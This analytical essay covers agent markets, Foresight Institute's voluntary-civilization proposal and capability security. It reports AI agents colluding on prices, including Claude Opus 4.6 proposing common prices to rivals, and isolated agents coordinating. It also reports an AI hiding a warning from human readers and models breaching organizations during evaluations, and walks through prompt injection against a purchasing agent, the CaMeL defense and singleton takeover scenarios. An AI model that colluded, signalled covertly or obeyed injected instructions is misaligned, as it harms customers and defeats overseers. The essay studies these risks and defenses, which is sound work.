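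All these agents could communicate only through prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents when Andon Labs tested it in a simulated vending business. Claude later noted that "my pricing coordination worked." Sellers can also divide up customers instead of agreeing on a price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves.

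How much this matters to the 1988 argument depends on the length of the supply chain. If collusion raises the translation program's costs for processor time and lookups by 22%, from 5 cents to 6.1 cents, the program will wrongly turn down pages worth between 5 and 6.1 cents to customers, but it will still translate everything worth more. A single markup therefore does limited damage. But in an agoric system, objects buy from objects that buy from others. If sellers at five successive stages each add 22%, the final price is 2.7 times what it would be without collusion. Prices would then be a poor guide to cost, and it would often be cheaper to do the work inside one firm.

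### What breaks collusion

Keppo and colleagues tried to break collusion by changing the sellers. They used an open reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 in a market much like the one Fish and colleagues used. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
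| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about the current period | 10% |
| One agent that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| One language model and one simpler learning program that keeps learning | 8% |

The patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, which would be enough for twenty sellers to collude in the derivation's simplified market. Here, five agents failed to collude. Unlike in the simplified market, these customers didn't all go to the cheapest seller. Even so, the most likely obstacle was coordination, since the agents were patient enough. The 36% for three agents is a reason not to assume that each additional seller reduces collusion.

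Most of the differences between sellers also lowered prices, but a difference in model size had almost no effect. The larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one followed it. Variety among AI systems therefore helps only if it makes it harder for them to understand or trust one another.

The theoretical paper *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It argues that human collusion is fragile because people forget, get angry and can't follow thousands of prices at once, while AI agents can study a market's whole history in milliseconds and punish every cheat without relenting. These advantages are plausible, and the effect of frequent price changes is consistent with the argument. But the paper assumes that agents will use their abilities to cooperate, and five capable agents failed to cooperate in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

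### Drexler's claim and copies of one model

In chapter 20 of his 2019 report, Drexler claimed that collusion among AI systems is fragile and that developers can readily prevent it. He was discussing highly intelligent question-answering systems that might cooperate against the people relying on them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation among AI agents in an undesired manner, which covers both this danger and price-fixing.

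The pricing experiments give Drexler's claim some support. Prices fell when the agents had different information or time horizons, or when they competed against a different kind of learning program, and developers can arrange all of these conditions. But Fish and colleagues found high prices even when nobody had tried to produce them, so developers can't rely on collusion failing by itself.

Collusion could be much less fragile among sellers that use copies of one model. In the derivation, a seller is tempted to cheat because it expects the others to keep their prices high when it cuts its own. But if two sellers use identical copies with the same instructions and information, and one copy finds a good reason to cut its price today, the other will probably find the same reason and do the same. Neither would get the whole $100. A copy that took this into account would expect to gain little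 from cheating, however impatient it was.

That reasoning requires a copy to know or suspect that its rival is a copy. The GPT-4 agents hadn't been told this and still charged high prices, so they didn't need such reasoning to collude. Copies also don't always collude, since some of Bichler and colleagues' pairs used the same setup on both sides and competed until prices were near cost. Different instructions and information would make copies less predictable to one another, but many businesses may buy the same pricing agent and leave its settings alone.

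Isolating the copies from one another is the obvious precaution, but it may be hard to enforce. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated in July. Even isolated sellers can see one another's prices, and in the pricing experiments that was enough for collusion.

Drexler's claim is therefore most plausible where one developer chooses the systems, decides what each can see and wants them to check one another. In an open market, no one has that control, and sellers profit if collusion succeeds. Miller and Drexler had made a similar point in *Markets and Computation*. Thomas Malone thought programmers could simply write traders that didn't take advantage of others, and they replied that this would work only within roughly the limits of a single firm, because in an open system the programmers themselves would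 have conflicting interests.

### Markets with regulators

The 1988 papers proposed nearly pure markets with a minimal framework of rules. In two 2025 papers, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, also propose that AI agents trade, but under closer supervision.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes markets of AI agents as "sandbox economies," which can arise by themselves or by design and can be more or less separate from the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading toward a large agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human one. A crash among agents could then spread to people's jobs and savings, and people with better agents could gain at everyone else's expense.

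The paper proposes using markets for more than allocating resources to the highest bidder. It suggests giving each person's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for resources. In the earlier example of the Mirandese leases, the customer who would pay $40 might have been richer than the other, or might have needed the translation more. If both had equal budgets, a higher bid would be better evidence of need. The paper also proposes "mission economies," in which agents earn rewards for contributing to a shared goal. Somebody has to choose that goal, so this brings back some of the central planning that Miller and Drexler wanted to avoid.

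Tomašev and colleagues also want systems that establish an agent's identity and track record, and oversight that can hold somebody responsible for what the agent does. These would help with the problems in the Magentic experiment. An assistant that could check a restaurant's awards would be harder to deceive, and a customer who could see an assistant's track record could avoid one that was easily deceived.

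In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents with complementary skills, even though no single agent has it. This is close to Drexler's idea of many services that can together do any task. Testing each agent separately could then miss what the group can do. They propose that agents trade in markets partly or wholly closed off from the outside world, where audits, reputation systems and human oversight limit the risks the group creates.

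This proposal uses the market to control agents as well as to allocate resources. An agent that has to pay for resources and keep a good reputation has reasons to behave well, and its transactions leave records for auditors. *Comparative Ecology* had also relied on rules and reputation to make honest trade profitable, but it assumed that customers would do most of the monitoring.

Both proposals could make traders more competent by supplying some of the checks that agents fail to make themselves. Ensuring that prices are informative is harder. An auditor might discover agents that discuss prices in messages, and a rule that halts trading could limit a sudden crash. But two agents that each keep their price 22% too high, without exchanging messages, would cause no sudden movement and leave no record of an agreement. To recognize the markup, the auditor would need to know the competitive price.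 The researchers knew that price in the experiments because they had designed the market, but an auditor of a real market would have to estimate it from costs and demand that the sellers know better.

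## How would a voluntary civilization of humans and AIs work?

An auditor with power over a whole market of AI agents needs watching too. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann would rather have the participants watch one another. They describe this idea in a 2017 paper and in *Gaming the Future*, which Duettmann later revised. Miller has also explained it in talks such as Foresight Institute's *Civilization as relevant superintelligence* (2018).

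### Why the strong would ask for consent

The argument begins with the different things people want, such as growing a pristine garden, exploring new worlds and pursuing knowledge, which are examples from Foresight Institute's *Overview* of the book. These people are unlikely to agree on what civilization is for, but they can agree not to force their aims on one another. The authors therefore base their approach on consent, which they expect to lead toward Pareto improvements. However, parties strong enough to take what they want need a reason to seek consent.

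In *Skim the Manual*, Duettmann (2025) draws on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two strangers can share $100. Each writes down a claim without talking to the other, and if the claims add up to more than $100, neither gets anything. Both will probably write $50, because each can expect the other to choose it. Such a choice is called a *Schelling point*. Duettmann thinks consent is becoming a Schelling point for civilization, much as a river can become the border between two countries that are tired of fighting. Breaking the rule of consent may sometimes benefit whoever breaks it, but each exception makes it easier for others to break it too.

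This gives a party a reason to respect the rule only while it needs others. Suppose a company could seize a rival's warehouse worth $10 million, but its customers and suppliers would respond by ending trade that earns it $3 million a year. After four years, it would have lost $12 million, more than it gained from the seizure. A company that produced everything it needed would not face this loss. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* therefore warns that the rule could collapse if one entity grew nearly as large as the rest of the world.

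### Civilization as a superintelligence

The claim that civilization is already a superintelligence comes from a 1988 passage in which Miller and Drexler compare the problems that a person and an industrial civilization could solve if each were inside a box. Duettmann quotes this passage, as does *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann.

Duettmann uses a post office to show how civilization lets people use each other's knowledge without having to learn it. A customer hands the clerk a package and an address. The clerk doesn't need to know that the package is a birthday present, and the customer doesn't need to know about trucks, airplanes and schedules. The counter between them works like encapsulation between software objects.

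The economist Glen Weyl, whom Duettmann thanks for a seminar that helped shape the book, makes a similar claim in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), where he describes religions, governments and corporations as superintelligent. His example is *kaizen*, the Japanese manufacturing practice in which line workers learn selected facts about the whole production process and use them to improve their own step. This is good evidence that an organization can hold more knowledge than its members do. But the managers decide which facts to pass on, so a factory like this is closer to comprehensive AI services than to a market.

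Peterson and colleagues also changed the 1988 claim. Miller and Drexler had thought that a market as a whole typically had no goals, and that it served people because people supplied the money. Peterson and colleagues still deny that civilization has a *utility function*, meaning a single ranking of outcomes that it tries to maximize. But they think it has a tropism, Drexler's word for the tendencies of a system of services, and tends to grow toward Pareto improvements, so they conclude that it already serves human interests. The book goes a little further and describes civilization as "aligned with human interests."

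If people consent to trade only when they expect to gain, then trade serves those who take part, to the extent that they have something others want. So far the participants have been humans and human institutions. If most trade took place among AIs, then by the same reasoning civilization would be aligned with AIs. Peterson and colleagues accept this, and say that their argument depends on humans having skills or capital to offer.

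### Objections to calling civilization aligned

Duettmann also cites historical evidence. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did. These figures show that life has improved enormously, but not that voluntary cooperation was the cause. Governments also contributed by building sewers and requiring children to attend school. Duettmann credits competition and digitalization with reducing pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, but in the United States, legal limits on emissions caused much of the reduction.

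In Foresight Institute's *Fireside chat with Mark Miller @ Vision Weekend US 2024* (2025), Miller describes large institutions as superintelligences whose minds work very differently from human ones. Until a few hundred years ago, he says, most of them were tools of terrible oppression. He credits the change to inventions such as democracy, the rule of law, separation of powers and double-entry bookkeeping. If he is right, civilization has served human interests only recently and depends on particular institutions to do so. That is a reason to preserve those institutions, as he wants to, but also to doubt that just any large network of traders will serve people.

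Bayesian Investor compares humans in an AI civilization to cats. Cats can't negotiate, yet they do remarkably well at getting food, affection and medical care from people. But people also spay them, and cats can't influence that decision. A civilization can serve someone's interests very well without giving them a say. Foresight Institute acknowledges a related problem when it blames atrocities against animals on the lack of any voluntary framework between species, but it says people still have time to set one up with AIs.

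Bayesian Investor also doubts that anyone can say what counts as voluntary. Computers give off heat, and a large enough population of AIs could warm the Earth until biological life suffered. Suppose an AI business earns $50 a day from a computation whose heat spoils $60 worth of a neighboring farmer's crops each day. If the farmer has a right to cool air, the business would have to pay him at least $60 a day, so it gives up the computation. If the business has a right to release heat, the farmer can pay it $55 a day to stop. The computation stops either way, and all the dealings are voluntary, but the farmer loses nothing under the first rule and $55 a day under the second.

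Consent is meaningful only if the parties already know who has which rights. Duettmann argues that these rights, along with contracts and prices, developed over thousands of years, and that people can keep revising them from within. But humans did the negotiating throughout that history, so it gives no reason to expect the same results when AIs do much of the negotiating.

### AIs as parties

In 1988, Miller and Drexler proposed letting programs make decisions because this made good use of knowledge; they saw no moral case for the freedom of simple programs. The Foresight texts describe future AIs as players with their own goals, whose consent matters as human consent does.

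In the book, Foresight Institute suggests that specialized AIs could come to have *felt goals*, because a goal that begins as a means to something else can end up mattering in itself. For example, evolution favored parents who cared for their children because this spread their genes, but parents now love their children for the children's own sake. The same could happen with AIs, but the evidence comes from animals with a long evolutionary history, and it doesn't show that a translation program will ever value translation for its own sake.

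The book also gives a practical reason that doesn't depend on feelings. Nobody can foresee or judge every goal that an AI might have. But the book argues that people don't need to worry about an AI's goals if it can get resources only from parties who agree to provide them. An AI that wanted a million paperclips would have to earn the money to buy them. This argument depends on the rule of consent holding, and it assumes that the AI can't trick people into agreeing.

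Treating AIs as parties creates problems for both of the earlier designs. In the 1988 storage scheme, an object that couldn't pay rent lost its space. Miller and Drexler didn't mind, because bankruptcy couldn't hurt a program. If the program has interests, enforcing the same rule might mean killing someone for missing a payment.

Comprehensive AI services has the opposite difficulty, because Drexler's developers can alter or replace a service whenever they like. Peterson and colleagues compare their proposal to his plan for AIs limited to particular problems, and their book repeats his account of automated research. But if a service were a party that may refuse, altering or replacing it at will would be the kind of involuntary interaction that the book opposes. A developer could reasonably treat a simple translation service as a tool and a more advanced AI as a party, but would need a way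 to tell them apart.

The 1988 argument still supports letting AIs make their own decisions where they know something that others don't, but it doesn't support giving them rights against their owners. An argument for such rights has to be based on the AIs' interests, or on the danger of teaching powerful AIs that the strong may ignore the weak.

### The case against a singleton

Miller says he began the book partly in reaction to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 study of AI risk. In Miller's reading, one AI would take permanent control of the world, and philosophers would try to ensure beforehand that it had good goals. He saw this as a plan for a dictatorship. Peterson and colleagues borrow a point from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political philosophy advanced once people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler.

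They add that if people can control the first superintelligent AI well enough to choose its goals, they can also stop it from taking over. People could then deploy it in many places, for many parties with different aims. But these are different abilities. A company might be able to choose its AI's goals, but it would have to give up its lead to share that AI with rivals. And if nobody knows how to give an AI good goals, making a thousand AIs produces a thousand with bad goals. The authors would reply that the thousand could hold one another in check.

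That reply requires the AIs to stay fairly equal. Suppose one AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and its holdings double every month while everyone else's stay the same. After six months, the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's is 64 to 99, and the others could still outmatch it together. A month later, the ratio is 128 to 99. Peterson and colleagues concede that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a gradual one, although their picture of a balanced civilization fits a gradual one much better.

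The 1988 argument that central planners can't gather enough knowledge to allocate resources well doesn't count against a singleton, because a singleton wouldn't have to plan everything centrally. As Bayesian Investor points out, a company can pay its employees in shares, so that all of them want higher profits, and still let them decide how to do their jobs. Miller and Drexler themselves described markets inside a computer with a single owner, so a dictator could run an excellent agoric system. The objection to a dictator is about power, and has to rest on the danger of war before the dictator takes power and the lack of any remedy afterward.

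Bayesian Investor accepts that a world dictator is a frightening prospect but objects to the book's goal of preventing one "at all costs," because human extinction would be worse. Which risk is given priority matters for policy, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Miller showed in *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, a four-hour Foresight Institute debate that Peterson moderated in 2025. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* describes Yudkowsky as wanting a treaty that bans everyone from building superintelligence, and Miller as replying that such a pause would make a singleton more likely. A secret project would have fewer rivals under a ban, but Miller's conclusion also requires that the ban fail, since a ban that worked would prevent any superintelligence, including a singleton.

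### Dividing power

According to Foresight Institute's summary of one of his podcasts, Miller thinks that besides having many AIs, a civilization needs institutions that arrange the divided power properly. Separation of duties within a company is a simple example. If one employee approves payments and another sends them, neither can steal from the company alone, but together they can still pay its bills.

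Peterson and colleagues' main model is the United States Constitution, which sets branches of government against one another and leaves some powers to the states. This makes government slower, but they think the delay is worth it. They also admire the founders for trying to avoid tyranny rather than design the best possible government. Peterson and colleagues say the Constitution kept most of its integrity for 150 years. It also protected slavery for more than seventy of those years. Its checks and balances protected people who had a place in the system, which suggests that they might not protect humans if AIs write the next constitution.

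Duettmann wants the parties to act together when one of them grows too strong. She cites the Peace of Westphalia, the 1648 settlement that ended the Thirty Years' War and made outside powers responsible for defending it. By analogy, an AI that began to dominate its neighbors would face a coalition of the others. The coalition would have to notice and act before the AI outgrew it, which in the example of the doubling AI might mean within months.

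Somebody also has to look for hidden weapons and other preparations for an attack. Peterson and colleagues prefer a network of automatic monitors that reveals nothing to humans until an agreed alarm goes off, because a government that watched everybody could abuse what it learned. An early attempt was ThinThread, a program that William Binney started at the US National Security Agency. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could decrypt it only if a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled the program just before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

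The monitors would also watch one another and use force against any that malfunctioned. They would maintain what the paper calls "an effective monopoly of force," which sounds much like a singleton. The authors respond that no single party would control the system, because its design would be public and everyone would switch it on at once. But a country that finished its own version early might attack instead of waiting for the others, and the authors admit they see no simple answer to this.

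### One agreement, from offer to dispute

Suppose Ana, a local historian, wants an index of 2,000 handwritten letters. Her AI assistant finds an independent AI indexer, and the two agree on $400 for delivery by noon on Friday. The indexer keeps its earnings and may turn down work, so it is a party to the deal rather than Ana's tool.

Peterson and colleagues list six ways to make sure that whoever accepts a request does what the requester wants. Each is weak by itself, and they recommend using them together.

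| Method | What Ana does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Picks an indexer with good reviews | Some reviews may be false |
| Inspect its internals | Has another program examine its code | The code may not predict its behavior |
| Limit its actions | Gives it access only to the scanned letters | It can still do the job badly |
| Explain the request | Asks for every name, place and date | She forgets to mention nicknames |
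| Reward cooperation | Pays on delivery | The payment rewards delivery, not accuracy |
| Monitor the effects | Checks 50 letters herself | She may miss errors in the other 1,950 |

Ana also has to understand what she is authorizing. Miller calls this the alignment problem "in the small," and Foresight awards the Norm Hardy Prize for work on it. A secure computer can limit the indexer to the files Ana has chosen, but it won't help if a confusing screen leads her to choose her bank statements by mistake.

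The two parties then put the deal into software. In an example from Foresight Institute, two people instruct their assistants to, for example, hand over one person's contribution as soon as the other's arrives. The assistants are open source, so both sides can read the instructions beforehand. Ana's assistant will release the $400 when the index arrives, and the indexer will send the index once it sees the assistant is holding the money. Neither has to trust the other to go first, provided their computers are secure.

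The index arrives on Thursday and the assistant pays. On Friday, Ana finds wrong dates in 10 of the 50 letters she checks. The indexer answers that the handwriting was poor and that the agreement set no standard for accuracy. The software can verify that a file has arrived, but it can't judge its quality.

Foresight Institute recognizes that no contract can cover everything. People fill the gaps with shared customs, and they refuse to hire those who break their word. Suppose careless work saved the indexer $150 in computing costs and an honest job earns it $20. If Ana would have hired it only once more, her refusal costs it $20, leaving it $130 ahead. It would have to lose eight jobs before carelessness stopped paying, so other customers have to hear Ana's complaint and believe it.

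The same punishment could be much harsher for Ana. If she withheld payment, thousands of AIs might learn of it within seconds and refuse to deal with her. Bayesian Investor wonders whether AIs will avoid even a person who once missed a deadline by five seconds. The AIs may not worry much about humans refusing to hire them, especially if most of their customers are other AIs.

The book's chapter on AI doesn't describe how to settle such a dispute. Ana and the indexer could name three arbitrators in advance and have the assistant hold the money until two of them agreed. This would divide the power to decide, as the book generally recommends, but three arbitrators might charge more than the $400 at stake.

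Peterson and colleagues are wary of letting people overrule a contract afterward. In 2016, a hacker exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about $60 million in the blockchain's currency. Ethereum's community switched to a new version of the system in which the theft had never happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a "terrible precedent," since people who can undo one contract may undo others. But without the switch, the investors would have lost their money to a programming mistake. Ana would be in the same position if her assistant had paid the indexer for an empty file.

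### When AIs cooperate better than humans do

AIs may be able to make agreements with one another that Ana can't make with them. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that such programs can both cooperate even where one would normally expect defection. Ana can't offer anyone a proof about her own mind. She can let an open-source assistant make such agreements for her, but only in matters that she leaves entirely to it.

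Foresight Institute warns that AIs could use such commitments to cooperate better with one another than with humans. They may also be able to cooperate secretly. The chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had damaging inside information about Microsoft and instructions not to disclose it. When asked about the shares, the AI remarked that clouds were gathering on the horizon. Human readers took this as a comment on the weather, but another AI understood it as a warning about Microsoft.

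Yudkowsky expects highly capable AIs to cooperate so well that they would in effect become a single AI, and the checks among them would then not protect humans. Bayesian Investor compares humans in that position to kindergartners who want more cookies. The children could in principle organize, but the teachers have better ways to communicate and a century of experience with children.

Miller proposes having many AIs with very different kinds of minds, so that each is in a minority and has to offer the others something. This gives AIs a reason to cooperate with each other, but a reason to include humans only if humans have something to offer or could cause trouble if left out. Bayesian Investor puts more hope in Drexler's methods for preventing collusion, and gives them a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. But David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University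 of Toronto, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive the arrival of AGI.

### Foresight's recent work

The Foresight Institute has put much of its effort into security, which the rest of the plan depends on. By the end of 2024, it had held three annual workshops on security and on AI with many independent players. In 2025 it offered grants for secure AI, ran an online seminar group on secure AI and planned another workshop on AI safety. It also continues to publish talks, including two recorded in December 2025, Jesse Posner's "Fiduciary AI: The New Architecture of Freedom" and a talk on identity and meaning in science-fiction futures by Richard Ngo, the critic of comprehensive AI services.

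Duettmann published the revised book in eight parts on LessWrong. Many readers there share Yudkowsky's worries, but by the autumn of 2025 the parts had drawn only twelve comments, just one of them on the chapter about AI. The comments on the chapter about voluntary cooperation are friendly. One reader is building a "negotiable society of digital twins" based on the work. Another, Nathan Helm-Burger, thinks that voluntary contracts with decentralized enforcement may be humanity's best hope of escaping its destructive races. He worries that the plan needs the agreement of a very large number of people, who may not have much time because of AI. He suggests having language models explain the proposal to everyone individually.

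## How much can capability security guarantee?

The deals in the Foresight vision depend on computers that keep each party's programs out of everyone else's files. The 1988 argument also depends on secure computers, because a program that can seize processor time need not buy it. Miller and Drexler relied on capability security to prevent such theft, and Peterson and colleagues rely on it to restrain AIs far more intelligent than people.

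### A purse and a catalogue

Suppose the manager of a dental office sets up an AI agent to buy printer supplies. She gives it a capability for a purse (an account containing $50) and another for reading a supplier's catalogue. The office also has $20,000 in a bank account and a file of patient records.

Under the access rules in *Markets and Computation*, the agent starts with only the purse and the catalogue, both built in by the manager. It can gain another capability if a holder of that capability sends it. For example, a seller might send it a capability for paying money into the seller's account. The agent also has access to anything it creates. If it writes a helper program to compare prices, it can give the helper access to the catalogue but not the purse.

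The agent didn't create the bank account, and the manager didn't build in access to it, so the agent could get access only from someone or something that already has it. Suppose only the manager and the payroll program have access, and the payroll program can't send messages to the agent, directly or through other programs. Then only the manager can give the agent access. She can work this out by tracing the paths messages can take, without predicting what the agent will try.

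Now a thief sends the agent a message that looks like a notice from the supplier, and the agent believes every word.

| What the message tells the agent to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay all its money to the sender | The office loses $50 |
| Reveal its budget and shopping list | The thief learns both |
| Change the price of toner in the catalogue | Fails, because the agent can only read the catalogue |
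| Pay $5,000 from the bank account | Fails, because the agent has no capability for the account |
| Send the patient records | Fails, because the agent has no capability for the file |
| Ask the manager for another $200 | Depends on the manager |

Capability security therefore limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. If the office's software refills the $50 purse every working day, a fraud that nobody notices costs $1,000 in 20 working days. If a thousand offices use the same gullible agent, a thief could take $50,000 by sending them all the same message. The manager could use a purse that can pay only approved suppliers, which would stop most thieves. But a message could still trick the agent into spending $50 on the wrong toner.

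### Permission lists and the confused deputy

Mainstream operating systems instead use permission lists, which record who may use each file. When a program names a file, the system checks whether the program has permission to use it. The purchasing agent would often run with all the manager's permissions, so the thief could also use the message to reach the bank account and the patient records.

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how such a system failed at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, which translates a program into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for the notes. The compiler overwrote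 the billing records because it had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two masters and couldn't keep them separate. More rules didn't help much. The compiler couldn't simply refuse to write notes in its own directory, because some customers might have legitimate reasons to put them there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some programs needed more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen *ands* and *ors*.

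In a capability system, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A customer who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to give. The compiler uses a separate capability for its statistics, so it can't mix up the two. Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage, but his capability systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with permission lists, because capabilities replaced so many other mechanisms.

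This solution works because the customer has to supply the authority along with the request. But the thief who writes to the purchasing agent supplies only a request, and the agent pays from its own funds. An agent that relies on other people's messages to decide how to use its capabilities can still be a confused deputy, though it can misuse only the capabilities it has.

### Rules that programs cannot break

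Miller and Drexler thought computing systems could establish rules as "genuine constraints," whereas the law can only punish people who break rules. Suppose a manager sends an employee shopping with the office credit card and a $50 limit. He can still spend $500, though she can fire him afterward. If she gives him $50 in cash instead, he can't overspend, but he could still break into the office safe. A program, by contrast, can act only through the operations that the system underneath it provides. If none of those operations creates a capability for somebody else's account, no program can create one, however clever it is.

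For the same reason, the rules have to apply at the lowest level that an attacker can reach. *Markets and Computation* illustrates this with an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. If an interpreter stops the programs inside it from altering one another's memory but runs on an insecure machine, a program outside the interpreter can still alter their memory directly. Security depends on programs being unable to do certain things, and a new layer of software can't remove abilities that exist beneath it, even though it can add new ones.

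Such constraints matter more in an open market than within a company. In the podcast interview that Agoric published, Miller says companies can manage with insecure boundaries between their own programs because they choose whom to admit and can punish abuse. An open market can't rely on either safeguard. According to the 1988 paper, without capability security every object would also have to verify every message it received, and the overhead would be too high for small objects. Protected property therefore makes small trades cheaper, which also helps a market reach sufficient scale.

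### What the seL4 proofs cover

The lowest layer of software in most computers is the operating system's kernel, which controls the hardware. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. At that rate, an operating system with 20 million lines would have at least 20,000 bugs. Even if programmers have improved since that estimate, Heiser expects thousands of bugs.

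seL4, the kernel that Drexler cited in 2019, has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines and controls access through capabilities. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its code does exactly what its specification says. The proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of code, and a computer checked it.

A kernel could follow a bad specification perfectly, so the team also proved that seL4 can enforce three security properties. *Confidentiality* means one program can't get another's information without authorization, *integrity* means it can't change the other's data, and *availability* means it can't interfere with the other's resources. Miller matches these to the three things agoric systems have to protect: information, access and resources.

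seL4 treats memory much as the 1988 papers proposed. It hands out all free memory when the computer starts, and a program that later wants the kernel to do something that takes up memory has to supply that memory itself. No program can therefore exhaust the kernel's memory at everyone else's expense. A newer version can also charge the processor time that a service uses to the client that requested it. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, this version now has a proof of correctness on one type of processor. seL4 doesn't set prices, but it does give programs resources that they can hold and pass on.

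The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found verified code departing from its specification. The foundation promotes seL4, but anyone can check the proofs. The foundation also reports finding small defects in every class of kernel code that the proofs don't cover.

The uncovered parts include about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, according to seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. They currently apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core. For the 64-bit processors found in most PCs, seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists a proof that the code matches its specification, but no proofs of the security properties.

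Such gaps can matter. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a July 2026 release that fixed a flaw that could crash the kernel on some older Arm processors when a program used an outdated capability. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and the foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems.

Proofs are also hard to extend to larger programs. Heiser says the effort of a proof grows with the square of the specification's length. If seL4's first proof took 11 person-years, a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100. Dividing it into ten independent modules could at best reduce this to 110. He reports early signs that automated tools can verify small components one at a time. But most programs that run on seL4 have no proof, so a payment program could be perfectly isolated and still pay the same bill twice.

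### Capabilities for language-model agents

A kernel can block a language model's access to a file, but it can't detect whether the model is acting for its user or for a stranger whose email the model has just read. The thief's message to the purchasing agent was an *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while it works.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a defense called CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and can only extract the information the plan asks for. An ordinary program called an interpreter then carries out the plan and checks each tool use against a policy.

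Suppose the manager asks for the toner a supplier recommended by email, if it costs less than $50. The plan is to read the email, have the second model extract the product's name, look up its price in the catalogue and order it if the price is low enough. A hidden instruction in the email to send the patient records has no effect, because the plan has no such step. But the attacker can still make the second model extract the name of a useless product that costs $49. CaMeL labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it, so a policy could block orders based on email from unknown senders.

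CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike a capability in the 1988 sense, a label doesn't by itself give its holder the right to use anything. It only provides facts for a policy that somebody has to write correctly. Hardy's fourteen *ands* and *ors* show how complicated such policies can become.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents that includes prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while performing comparably on the tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it was much more secure than three simpler defenses, which were limiting the tools the model can use, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The loss of usefulness was fairly modest. A benchmark includes only a sample of the attacks someone might try, so CaMeL's design, which prevents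 an injection from adding a step to the plan, is better evidence of security than its score.

Later designs build on CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on a plan before it runs, including a check that the plan will eventually do what it should. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the approach to agents that communicate with one another.

Trade between agents is a difficult case because a negotiator has to respond to its trading partner's messages, all of which are untrusted. A purchasing agent's plan might be to accept any offer below $50 and otherwise try another seller. But if the seller offers a refurbished printer for $45 with toner included, and the plan has no step for this, the agent must either ignore a possible bargain or let an untrusted message change what it does. CaMeL is designed to prevent the latter, so a very secure agent may be a less competent trader.

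### Where the guarantees stop

Capability security can't correct a mistake about who should have access. If the manager accidentally gives the agent the bank account instead of the purse, the agent can spend $20,000 even though seL4 is working perfectly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In some configurations of seL4, developers can describe which capabilities each program should hold, and a verified program sets up the system accordingly. This prevents errors in carrying out the description, but the description may be wrong.

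Programs that are secure individually can also fail when combined. Anjana Rajan writes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability."

Other losses come from access that somebody granted on purpose. In the interview Agoric published, Miller says simple bugs in smart contracts written by experts have caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars overnight. A contract has to let strangers call some of its functions, and a secure system would reliably carry out those calls even when a thief uses one to steal in a way the programmer didn't foresee.

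Information can also leak without any program gaining access to it. Suppose an object protects a secret with a password of eight lowercase letters, and checks each guess letter by letter until it finds a mistake. An attacker who can measure how long the check takes can tell how many letters were right before the first mistake. They can then work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses, although there are about 209 billion possible passwords. This kind of leak is called a *timing channel*, and seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover it.

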